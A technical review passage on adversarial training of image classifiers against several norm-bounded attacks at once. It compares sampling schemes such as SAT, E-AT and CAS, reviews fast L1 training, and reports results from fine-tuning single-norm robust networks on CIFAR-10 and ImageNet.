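*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) introduced stochastic adversarial training (SAT) as part of a larger method. For each batch, SAT picks L1, L2 or L∞ with equal probability, runs that attack on every image and updates the weights using the attacked images. Madaan and colleagues conjectured that training must cover the whole threat model over time, but not in every batch.

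SAT is a noisy version of AVG. Let g_p be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights when the images carry an attack in norm p. AVG moves the weights along the mean of the three gradients. SAT moves them along a single gradient chosen at random, whose expected value is that same mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[g_p] = \tfrac13\,(g_1+g_2+g_\infty)$$

Sampling one norm per batch adds variance, which grows with the differences between the three gradients. Training on small batches is already noisy, though, and over a long run each norm is drawn about equally often. In 80 epochs, the length of Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 runs, SAT attacks each image about 27 times in each norm.

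A SAT batch takes as many forward and backward passes as a single-norm batch, and an AVG batch takes three times as many. Adding a fourth norm would increase the passes per AVG batch by a third without changing the number per SAT batch. However, SAT would then use each norm in fewer batches, and might need more epochs for a large set of norms. On a ResNet-18, Croce and Hein measured 161 seconds per epoch for SAT and 479 for AVG, which matches the threefold difference in passes.

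The noise does little visible harm to union accuracy. In the same experiments, SAT reached 40.4% and AVG 40.1%. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, they reached 45.7% and 45.1%, again within the variation between runs. The comparison slightly favours SAT, because Croce and Hein trained it with APGD but used older attacks with fixed step sizes for AVG. APGD is the better attack and may have made up for some of the loss from the noise.

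SAT also has AVG's main weakness, which is that it gives every norm the same share of the batches even when one norm accounts for nearly all the failures. On CIFAR-10 that norm is usually L∞, which gets only a third of SAT's batches.

### E-AT: a draw weighted by error

E-AT chooses only between L1 and L∞, since robustness to both largely carries over to L2. It also keeps a running average of the robust error in each norm, meaning the share of attacked training images that the network misclassifies. One epoch goes as follows:

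1. Clear both running averages.
2. Choose L1 or L∞ for the next batch, with probabilities that depend on the averages.
3. Run the chosen attack on the batch.
4. Update the weights on the attacked images.
5. Add the batch's robust error to the average for the chosen norm, leave the other average alone, and return to step 2.

The probability of choosing norm p is

$$P(p) = \frac{\mathrm{rerr}_p}{\mathrm{rerr}_1+\mathrm{rerr}_\infty}, \qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}$$

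Updating the averages requires no extra attacks, because each batch already gives the error for the norm it used. Resetting the averages every epoch keeps old errors from influencing later choices of norm. When fine-tuning lasts only one epoch, as it does on ImageNet, there is no later reset, so the high errors from the first batches affect the averages until the end.

Croce and Hein justify the weighting by noting that the norm with the highest error largely determines the error in the union. A uniform draw works to reduce the sum of the two errors. Weighting each norm by its own error works, roughly, to reduce the sum of their squares, because

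$$\nabla\,\tfrac12\big(r_1^2+r_\infty^2\big) = r_1\nabla r_1 + r_\infty\nabla r_\infty$$

where r stands for the robust error in a norm. Squaring gives more importance to the larger error. The rule is therefore a compromise between treating both norms alike and always attacking the weaker one. The correspondence is only approximate, since training lowers the loss and not the error itself.

Take a ResNet-18 trained against L∞ alone, with 48.1% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 7.7% under L1. Its errors are 0.519 and 0.923, so

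$$P(1) = \frac{0.923}{0.923+0.519} \approx 0.64$$

and nearly two batches in three get an L1 attack. Suppose that L1 accuracy then rises to 30% while L∞ accuracy slips to 46%. The errors are now 0.70 and 0.54, and the probability of L1 falls to 0.56. After three epochs of E-AT, the network has 48.7% accuracy in L1 and 44.3% in L∞, which gives a probability of 0.48. L∞ has become the weaker norm and now gets slightly more than half the batches.

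These probabilities come from test accuracy under strong attacks. The algorithm uses errors on training batches under a shorter attack, so its probabilities will differ somewhat.

### What the weighting adds

Croce and Hein compared error-weighted sampling with a uniform random choice between L1 and L∞ by fine-tuning ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for three epochs. The first two numeric columns show the result of applying the sampling rule to the networks' test accuracies before and after weighted fine-tuning. The union accuracies are averages over five runs.

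| Network trained against | P(L1) at the start | P(L1) at the end | Union: uniform draw | Union: weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.64 | 0.48 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| L2 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 38.9 | 39.4 |
| L1 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 39.6 | 40.3 |

Error weighting helps most when it favours the same norm throughout training. For the L∞-robust network, it first favours L1 and later slightly favours L∞, so the overall mix is probably close to even. This may be why random and error-weighted sampling give the same union accuracy. For the L1-robust network, it favours L∞ throughout, which raises L∞ accuracy by 0.7 points and lowers L1 accuracy by 0.5. That is worthwhile because this network's union accuracy depends almost entirely on L∞. The half-point gain for the L2-robust network is smaller than the variation between runs.

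Results are similarly mixed when training starts from random weights. On the ResNet-18, random and error-weighted sampling both reach a union accuracy of 42.4%. On the WideResNet-28-10, weighting raises it from 45.1% to 46.4%, with most of the improvement in L∞. On MNIST, weighting raises the average from 45.9% to 50.6%, but both figures have a standard deviation of about four points.

The choice of norms often matters more than the weighting. E-AT with uniform sampling beats SAT by 1.2 to 2.0 points in all three fine-tuning comparisons and in full training of the ResNet-18. Dropping L2 raises the share of L∞ batches from a third to a half, which probably explains much of the gain. The exception is the WideResNet, where uniform E-AT scores 0.6 points below SAT and E-AT beats SAT only with the weighting.

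### Why an L1 batch can cost more

Using one attack per batch fixes the amount of computation only if every attack takes the same number of steps. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein used ten steps in each norm. A ResNet-18 epoch took 151 seconds with L∞ attacks and 195 with L1. On the WideResNet the times were 922 and 949 seconds, a difference of 3%. The extra time for L1 probably comes mostly from the projection, which sorts the changes to the input by size and takes the same time regardless of the size of the network.

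On ImageNet, however, Croce and Hein used five steps for L∞ and 15 for L1, because the L1 attack makes slower progress. As they explained in earlier work on L1 attacks, one L∞ step can change every value in the image, while the steepest L1 step changes very few. They calculated that, with the limits on pixel values taken into account, the number changed is somewhat more than twice the L1 radius for a random image and a reasonable range of radii. That is about 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a little over 500 of the 150,528 in an ImageNet image.

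To make faster progress, L1-APGD starts with broad steps, which change 5% of all values in training, and then narrows them. At each adjustment, it counts the values changed in the best perturbation so far and sets the next step to change two thirds as many. On ImageNet, narrowing from 5% of the values to about 500 would take roughly seven adjustments if each cut the number by a third, so five steps are too few. The perturbations that raise the loss most also tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the L1 ball, where most changes are exactly zero, and these take many iterations to find.

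With five steps, an L∞ batch takes 12 passes. An L1 batch with 15 steps takes 32, or 2.7 times as many. Croce and Hein measured a larger difference in training time, with an ImageNet epoch taking about 6 hours for L∞ or L2, 20 for L1 and 13.5 for E-AT. An even split between L1 and L∞ would take 13 hours, so L1 probably got slightly more than half the batches in E-AT. This fits the weighting rule, since the model is less robust to L1 on ImageNet.

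E-AT's speed advantage over other schemes therefore depends on the dataset. At the same rates, a SAT epoch on ImageNet would take about 10.7 hours, since only a third of its batches use L1. E-AT's union accuracy there is about two points higher, but it also trains the network on more of the slow L1 batches. On MNIST, Croce and Hein used 50 steps for L1 and cut L∞ to five to save time, so an L1 batch takes more than eight times as long as an L∞ batch. The sampling rule doesn't account for this difference and would choose L1 just as often if both attacks took the same time.

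### Faster L1 training

Using fewer L1 attack steps would speed up training, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to withstand the perturbations the training attack produces but stays vulnerable to others of the same size. In L1 this can happen even with attacks of several steps. Croce and Hein suspected that standard L1 attacks always change about the same number of values and so leave much of the L1 ball unexplored. L1-APGD varies that number, and a ResNet-18 trained with ten steps of it kept 60.3% accuracy under AutoAttack in L1.

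In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues similarly concluded that attacks that change only the values with the largest gradients produce sparse perturbations, and that the network overfits to these and becomes vulnerable to denser ones. Dense L1 attacks are a serious threat. When Shirian and colleagues spread out their attacks on undefended networks, the effective number of changed values almost tripled and the attacks succeeded nearly as often.

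Jiang and colleagues' method, Fast-EG-l1, takes a single step along the whole gradient, as an L2 attack would, and then projects the result onto an L1 ball:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{B_1(\varepsilon_{\text{train}})}\!\left(\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon_1}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{train}} = 2\varepsilon_1$$

Here g is the gradient with respect to the image and Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training radius from the test radius of 12 to 24 raised robust accuracy from 38.2% to 50.3% and accuracy on unattacked images from 69.7% to 76.1%.

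Jiang and colleagues compared Fast-EG-l1 with multi-step training using APGD. On CIFAR-10, Fast-EG-l1 cut training time by about three quarters, from 2.58 hours to 0.67, and lowered L1 accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.8% to 50.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the time saving was the same and L1 accuracy at a radius of 6 fell from 42.2% to 38.0%. Fast-EG-l1 did better than the six other fast methods in the comparison, the best of which reached 48.4% on CIFAR-10 in 1.01 hours.

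These experiments cover training against L1 alone. In E-AT, the loss of L1 accuracy might matter little on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-18 has 53.0% accuracy against L1 attacks but only 43.0% against L∞ attacks. On ImageNet, where L1 attacks take the most compute, accuracy is also lowest against L1, so a similar loss would probably lower union accuracy directly. *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (2022) had already applied single-step training to all three norms together.

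### Choosing among 21 attacks

The advantage of one attack per batch grows with the number of attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks for ten epochs against 21 attacks in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2026, first posted in November 2025). Three were the usual L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. The others included artificial snow and fog, blur, JPEG compression and an attack based on a model of human perception.

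Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The reward for an attack has two parts. The first is how quickly the loss under that attack has been falling over its most recent uses. The second estimates how training on it affects the other attacks. Whenever the loss under some other attack has changed between two of its uses, CAS divides the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, according to how often each was used. The score for attack v is

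$$\exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

where R_v is the reward, N_v the number of times CAS has chosen the attack, N the total number of choices and α a constant, set to 10. The second term raises the score of attacks that CAS has rarely tried. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its score times a weight set by the user.

When training cannot reduce an attack's high error, E-AT keeps choosing that attack because the error is high, while CAS turns to attacks where training has recently helped. The table shows average robust accuracy over five runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On the two CIFAR datasets, the three norms count for half of the average over all attacks. PCGrad computes the gradients for all 21 attacks and removes the parts that conflict.

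| Method | CIFAR-10: three norms | CIFAR-10: all attacks | CIFAR-100: all attacks | SVHN: all attacks | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 53.8 | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 52.9 | 51.5 | 27.6 | 56.3 | 2,391 |
| CAS | 52.9 | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |
| AVG | 53.5 | 51.5 | 27.4 | 56.3 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 53.8 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 57.6 | 47,824 |

AVG takes about 20 times as long as SAT and is at most 0.4 points better over all attacks, so random sampling remains a good substitute for the full average even with 21 attacks. CAS improves on SAT by about half a point or less on the CIFAR datasets and by 1.9 points on SVHN. For the three norms alone, CAS has no clear benefit, and on CIFAR-10 it is 0.9 points worse than SAT. Wang and colleagues report averages over attacks, which can be high even when accuracy against one norm is low, so their results do not show whether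 CAS would improve union accuracy.

They justify CAS by arguing that random draws can pick the same attack several times in a row and push the weights too far in one direction. They also tried cycling through the attacks in a fixed order, which is the simplest remedy. This usually reduced the variation between runs, but it gave lower average accuracy than SAT over all attacks on all three datasets.

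### Per-batch sampling with different optimizers

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared three optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. With each one, they drew L∞ or L1 for each batch and attacked with APGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient with momentum, and AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately. Muon replaces the update to each weight matrix with an approximately orthogonal one, which limits how much a single update can stretch the matrix. The table gives union accuracy at the best checkpoint. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers.

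| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 40.4 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 29.6 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L | 32.5 | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20.2 | 2.5 | 16.2 |

Most of these differences are much larger than the gains from weighting the draw. Muon is best on the two WideResNets, though clearly only on the larger one, and SGD is best everywhere else. The ImageNet comparison used 2,000 validation images and little tuning. Yan and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low under small changes. It reached 40.6% on the WideResNet-34-10, more than any of the three optimizers in the table. SAM needs a second backward pass for each update, but the attack accounts for most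 of the computation, and in a run against L2 attacks SAM took only 12% longer than Muon.

Drawing a norm for each batch adds almost no training time when every attack has ten steps. With SGD on the WideResNet-34-20, 100 epochs took 51 hours and 59 minutes with both norms, 51 hours and 47 minutes with L∞ alone, and 52 hours and 18 minutes with L1 alone.

In the Muon run on that network, L1 accuracy also fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 11.1% at the last, while L2 accuracy rose slightly and L∞ accuracy fell by about two points. Yan and colleagues describe this as robust overfitting, a loss of robustness late in training, and recommend stopping early. A collapse in L1 alone also resembles the catastrophic overfitting seen in single-norm L1 training. If that was the cause, error-weighted sampling could make it worse. The network would still withstand the training attack, which would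 keep its running L1 error low. E-AT would then choose L1 less often just as the network lost its robustness to other L1 attacks.

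## Fine-tuning a single-norm robust model for a few epochs

Full training takes many epochs, even with only one attack per batch. Croce and Hein (2022) reduced that number by taking a network already robust in one norm and fine-tuning it with E-AT for three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one on ImageNet. They knew of no earlier attempt to make a single-norm model robust to multiple norms this way.

### The recipe

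The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a network trained against L∞, L2 or L1 attacks.
2. Set the learning rate, which scales every weight update, to 0.05 or 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.01 on ImageNet. For the transformer XCiT-S, use 0.0005.
3. Run E-AT with its error-weighted choice between L1 and L∞.
4. Divide the learning rate by ten after each third of the run. On CIFAR-10, that means one epoch at 0.05, one at 0.005 and one at 0.0005, or the same pattern starting from 0.01.

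Three epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, take fewer than 1,200 weight updates with batches of 128. One epoch on ImageNet takes about 5,000 with batches of 256. Croce and Hein tried both learning rates on CIFAR-10 and kept the better one, which was 0.05 for the smaller networks. Fine-tuning an unfamiliar network may therefore take two runs, one at each learning rate.

Several of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks had also been trained on images outside the standard training set. To fine-tune these, Croce and Hein added 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues introduced in 2019 and that a classifier had labelled. Half of each batch came from the standard set and half from the extra images. An epoch ended after one pass through the standard set, so it took twice as many updates as usual, and three epochs used at most 150,000 of the extra images. In the notes to their published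 code, Croce and Hein recommend fine-tuning such networks on the same extra data, but the code does not support this.

### Large networks on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein took most of their starting networks from RobustBench. The table shows the accuracy of five networks trained against L∞, before and after three epochs of E-AT. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width, so WideResNet-70-16 is by far the largest. An asterisk marks networks that used extra data.

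| L∞-robust network | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.7 → 86.2 | 50.9 → 46.0 | 59.4 → 70.1 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 87.2 → 88.3 | 56.6 → 49.3 | 63.7 → 71.8 | 8.5 → 51.2 | 8.5 → 46.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10* (Carmon) | 90.3 → 90.3 | 59.1 → 52.6 | 65.7 → 74.7 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 8.0 → 48.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10* (Gowal) | 89.9 → 91.2 | 62.9 → 53.9 | 67.2 → 76.0 | 10.8 → 56.9 | 10.8 → 50.1 |
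| WideResNet-70-16* (Gowal) | 90.7 → 91.6 | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |

Fine-tuning raised the WideResNet-70-16's union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, the highest reported on CIFAR-10 as of 2022, but lowered its L∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. Networks that started with higher L∞ accuracy tended to lose more of it, so the range across the five networks narrowed from 14.7 points to 8.3.

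Accuracy on unattacked images fell by 2.5 points for the ResNet-50 but held steady or rose slightly for the WideResNets. A rise is plausible because L∞ training at 8/255 lowers this accuracy more than L1 training at 12 does, and fine-tuning replaces about half of the L∞ batches with L1 batches.

Croce and Hein note that many of these networks beat the WideResNet-28-10 networks they had trained for multiple norms from random weights. The extra data probably explain much of that. Without extra data, the larger WideResNet-34-20 reached 46.2% after fine-tuning, about the same as the 46.4% reached by a WideResNet-28-10 trained with E-AT from random weights.

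These figures come from 1,000 test images, so a union accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Jiang and Singh repeated the fine-tuning and tested on all 10,000 images with the full AutoAttack. They measured a union accuracy of 51.6% for the WideResNet-70-16, and their results for the other four networks were also within two points of Croce and Hein's. They measured 89.6% accuracy on unattacked images for the same WideResNet, so the small rise in Croce and Hein's test may have been chance.

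### One epoch on ImageNet

Croce and Hein were the first to report a multi-norm robust model for ImageNet, where the usual L∞-robust models had almost no L1 robustness. The next table shows the effect of one epoch of E-AT. The two L∞-robust ResNet-50s come from different research groups, one led by Engstrom and the other by Bai.

| Network, initial robustness | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
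| ResNet-50 (Engstrom), L∞ | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 (Bai), L∞ | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| DeiT-S, L∞ | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S, L∞ | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom), L2 | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

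Fine-tuning lowered every network's accuracy on unattacked images by 2.0 to 8.1 points. Engstrom's L∞-robust ResNet-50 lost 4.9 points while its union accuracy rose from zero to 21.7%, and XCiT-S lost 4.8 points while its union accuracy rose from 2.7% to 26.7%. After fine-tuning, all five networks were least accurate against L1 attacks, and their union accuracy was only one to two points lower than their L1 accuracy.

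Jiang and Singh reproduced the ImageNet results less closely. On the full test set, they found union accuracies of 17.8% for Engstrom's L∞-robust ResNet-50 and 23.4% for XCiT-S, which are 3.9 and 3.3 points lower. Nearly all of the difference was in L1 accuracy, which was 18.8% instead of 24.0% for the ResNet-50 and 23.8% instead of 28.4% for XCiT-S. Accuracy on unattacked images was almost the same. The two groups tested with different attacks, and Jiang and Singh also trained with much smaller batches, so either the training or the evaluation could be the cause. The lower figures are the safer estimate because they come from more images and a stronger set of attacks.

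### Choosing the starting network

Some networks start with much higher union accuracy than others, but on CIFAR-10 this does not reliably predict how well they do after fine-tuning. The table compares the results of three epochs of E-AT from different starting networks, across three architectures. The ResNet-18 rows are single runs, and the WideResNets used extra data.

| Network | Initial training | No attack | Union |
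|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | L∞ | 83.7 → 82.3 | 7.7 → 41.2 |
| ResNet-18 | L2 | 88.2 → 85.4 | 23.1 → 39.1 |
| ResNet-18 | L1 | 87.1 → 83.5 | 22.0 → 40.1 |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 94.4 → 66.6 | 0.0 → 29.8 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞ | 88.7 → 86.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | L2 | 91.5 → 87.8 | 23.0 → 41.7 |
| ResNet-50 | perceptual | 82.6 → 83.7 | 27.7 → 42.3 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L∞ | 90.7 → 91.6 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
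| WideResNet-70-16 | L2 | 94.1 → 91.2 | 32.4 → 49.7 |

Among the robust starting points, the L∞ networks have the lowest union accuracy before fine-tuning and the highest afterwards, because networks acquire L1 robustness faster than L∞ robustness. The L∞-robust ResNet-50 gained 44.2 points in L1 over three epochs, while the L2-robust one gained only 13.4 points in L∞ and remained less robust to L∞ attacks than the L∞ network. L∞ is the hardest of the three norms on CIFAR-10, so it helps to start with a network that is already robust to it.

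The L∞ start beats the L2 start by only 1.5 to 2.1 points in single tests on 1,000 images, but it does so in all three architectures, and its average over five runs of the ResNet-18 was 2.8 points higher. On the two smaller networks, however, the L2 start gives 1.6 to 3.1 points more accuracy on unattacked images.

On ImageNet, L1 is the hardest norm, and the ResNet-50 trained against L2 was the best of the three starting points. Before fine-tuning, it had 14.0% accuracy in L1, while both L∞-robust networks had 0%. After fine-tuning, its union accuracy was 23.1%, compared with 22.6% for Bai's network and 21.7% for the other L∞-robust network. This evidence is weaker than on CIFAR-10 because the L2 network had trained at a radius of 3 instead of the test radius of 2, and it leads Bai's network by only half a point, with 3.4 points less accuracy on unattacked images.

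The initial training need not use any of the three norms. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 labelled "perceptual" in the table against perturbations limited by LPIPS, a measure designed to match how different two images look to people. After E-AT, its union accuracy was between those of the L∞ and L2 networks. It was also the only ResNet-50 that became more accurate on unattacked images, although it had started from a lower accuracy.

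An ordinary network with no adversarial training is a much worse starting point. After three epochs of E-AT, the ResNet-18 had lost 27.8 points of accuracy on unattacked images and reached only 29.8% union accuracy. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that adversarially fine-tuning ordinary pretrained networks on new tasks could similarly lead to poor performance, even with small perturbations. The paper calls this suboptimal transfer. Its remedy is to vary the attack radius during fine-tuning instead of using the full test radius from the first epoch. E-AT uses fixed radii, so a similar schedule might help it with ordinary networks.

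### The number of epochs

Most of the change happens in the first epoch. After one epoch of E-AT, the L∞-robust ResNet-50's accuracy under L1 attacks rose from 5.0% to 47.2%, while its accuracy under L∞ attacks fell from 50.9% to 46.6%. After three epochs, these were 49.2% and 46.0%. Its union accuracy was 42.8% after one epoch and 43.4% after three. The longer run raised union accuracy more for the L2-robust ResNet-50, from 39.7% to 41.7%, and for the L1-robust ResNet-18, from 37.6% to 40.1%. Short runs particularly reduce the L1-robust network's accuracy on unattacked images, which was 78.9% after one epoch and 83.5% after three.

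For longer runs, Croce and Hein used the ResNet-18, starting from either the L∞-robust network or an ordinary one. Each row below is a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule.

| Epochs of E-AT | L∞ start: no attack | L∞ start: L∞ | L∞ start: L1 | L∞ start: union | Ordinary start: no attack | Ordinary start: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7 | 48.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
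| 3 | 82.3 | 43.4 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 66.6 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 45.2 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 44.6 | 50.4 | 42.6 | 72.1 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 44.9 | 51.0 | 42.8 | 75.4 | 36.9 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 44.9 | 52.1 | 43.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 |

When training starts from the robust model, union accuracy changes little after five epochs. It dips at seven and is only 0.1 points higher at 15 than at five. The gain from three to five epochs may be partly due to chance. The three-epoch run in this table reached 41.2%, but five such runs averaged 42.2% with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the true gain is probably closer to one point than two.

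Longer fine-tuning steadily improves L1 accuracy and accuracy on unattacked images. After 15 epochs, the network labels 84.6% of unattacked images correctly, more than before fine-tuning and 2.7 points more than a ResNet-18 trained with E-AT from random weights. Union accuracy does not rise with them because it depends mainly on L∞ accuracy, which stays at about 45%.

The ordinary network keeps improving through epoch 15. By then it has 40.0% union accuracy, slightly less than the robust start gives after three epochs, and it is 6.3 points less accurate on unattacked images. According to Croce and Hein, Jeddi and colleagues (2020) had obtained robust networks from ordinary ones in ten epochs, but tested their robustness with a single 20-step run of PGD.

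On ImageNet, Croce and Hein also fine-tuned the L2-robust ResNet-50 for three epochs instead of one, which tripled the computation for modest gains. Union accuracy rose from 23.1% to 23.7%, L1 accuracy from 25.4% to 26.7%, and accuracy on unattacked images from 56.7% to 57.4%.

### From one norm to another

The same short fine-tuning can also switch a network's robustness from one norm to another single norm, using attacks in the new norm for every batch. The table shows the results after three epochs on CIFAR-10. Both WideResNets used extra data.

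| Starting network | Fine-tuned for | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, L∞ | none | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| | L2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| | L1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16, L2 | none | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| | L∞ | 92.3 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| | L1 | 92.8 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-18, L1 | none | 87.1 | 22.0 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
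| | L∞ | 82.7 | 44.2 | 66.6 | 25.4 |
| | L2 | 88.0 | 31.0 | 69.8 | 39.7 |

The L∞-robust WideResNet-70-16's accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2% in L1 but fell from 65.6% to 33.9% in L∞. The previous best L1 result was 60.3%, from the ResNet-18 in the table, a much smaller network trained without extra data. With E-AT, the WideResNet kept 54.3% in L∞ but reached only 58.3% in L1.

Models robust to L1 or L∞ attacks are easy to fine-tune for L2 robustness. The L1-robust ResNet-18 had 69.8% L2 accuracy after fine-tuning, about a point above the average for ResNet-18s trained against L2 from random weights. L∞ robustness is harder to gain by fine-tuning. The L2-robust WideResNet reached 58.5% L∞ accuracy, seven points below the network of the same size trained against L∞ throughout. The L1-robust ResNet-18 reached 44.2%, about four points below L∞ training from random weights.

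One epoch of fine-tuning was enough to produce similar changes on ImageNet. L1 fine-tuning raised the L1 accuracy of XCiT-S from 2.7% to 33.9%, but lowered its L∞ accuracy from 41.7% to 25.2% and its accuracy on unattacked images from 72.8% to 65.8%. L∞ fine-tuning gave the L2-robust ResNet-50 an L∞ accuracy of 31.5%, higher than the 29.8% of Engstrom's ResNet-50, which was trained against L∞. This fine-tuning also roughly halved the L2-robust model's L1 accuracy, from 14.0% to 7.5%.

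Fine-tuning for a single norm is the better choice when only that norm matters. After L2 fine-tuning, XCiT-S has practically the same L2 accuracy as after E-AT, and its accuracy on unattacked images is 3.5 points higher. L1 fine-tuning gives it 5.5 points more L1 accuracy than E-AT does.

### What carries over and what is lost

The speed of these changes suggests that a network can reuse much of what it learned from attacks in the first norm. A rough test is to compare two ResNet-18 models, one L∞-robust and one ordinary. Before fine-tuning, their accuracy under L1 attacks is 7.7% and 0%. After three epochs of E-AT, it is 48.0% for the L∞-robust model and 38.5% for the ordinary one.

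But the L∞-robust network also labels far more unattacked images correctly after fine-tuning. Of those images, 58% stay correct under the L1 attack for both networks. Under the L∞ attack, 53% stay correct for the L∞-robust network and 45% for the ordinary one. The L∞-robust start therefore helps in L1 by keeping the network accurate on unattacked images during fine-tuning, not by making its correct predictions harder to overturn. One likely explanation is that an ordinary network relies on features that small perturbations easily destroy, so adversarial training has to replace many of them at once. An L∞-robust network has already given up many of those features. The experiments measured only accuracy, so this explanation is an inference.

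Other work points the same way. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) found that a robust network can keep its robustness when it moves to a new dataset. To limit what the network forgets on the way, the paper adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(f_\theta(x),y) + \lambda_d\,\|z(x,\theta)-z_0(x,\theta_r^*)\|_2$$

Here z is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, z₀ is the output of the same layer in the original robust network with weights θ_r*, and λ_d sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping these features close to the originals helped preserve robustness and considerably raised accuracy on the new dataset.

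Forgetting is severe when training drops the old norm. The WideResNet-70-16 lost almost half of its L∞ accuracy in three epochs of L1 fine-tuning. Some robustness in the old norm can remain after such a short run, though. The L1-robust ResNet-18 still had 25.4% accuracy in L1 after L∞ fine-tuning, compared with 6.3% for a ResNet-18 trained only against L∞. Fine-tuning on individual attacks in turn does not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the sum of the network's robust accuracies fell.

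E-AT limits the loss by continuing to use L∞ attacks on roughly half the batches. The remaining loss looks more like a trade-off between the norms than forgetting, at least on the ResNet-18. Its L∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to an average of 44.3% over three epochs of E-AT. A ResNet-18 trained with E-AT from random weights had no earlier L∞ training to forget, yet it reached only 43.0%. Fifteen epochs of fine-tuning did not restore the lost accuracy either.

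Forgetting may play a bigger part on the larger networks. The WideResNet-70-16 lost 11.3 points, about three times as much as the ResNet-18, but there is no WideResNet-70-16 trained for multiple norms from random weights to compare it with. Jiang and Singh saw a substantial drop in L∞ accuracy on the training images after one epoch of E-AT on a ResNet-18. Their method, RAMP, kept about four points more L∞ accuracy than E-AT on one of the WideResNet-28-10s, so at least some of the loss is avoidable.

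*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) added penalties to Croce and Hein's fine-tuning approach and tested many pairs of old and new attacks, including some outside the three norms. Penalties based on adversarial perturbations improved union accuracy for most pairs, in one case by more than eight points, but those based on random noise lowered it for many pairs.

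### The cost of the starting network

Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with E-AT for three epochs takes eight minutes on one Tesla V100 graphics card, at 160 seconds per epoch. This assumes a suitable starting network already exists. Training one against L∞ attacks takes 80 epochs of 151 seconds each, or about 3.4 hours. The table combines these times with the accuracies above.

| Route to a multi-norm ResNet-18 | Time on one V100 | No attack | Union |
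|---|---|---|---|
| Existing L∞ network, 3 epochs of E-AT | 8 minutes | 82.7 | 42.2 |
| Existing L∞ network, 15 epochs of E-AT | 40 minutes | 84.6 | 43.2 |
| New L∞ network, then 3 epochs of E-AT | 3.5 hours | 82.7 | 42.2 |
| E-AT from random weights, 80 epochs | 3.6 hours | 81.9 | 42.4 |

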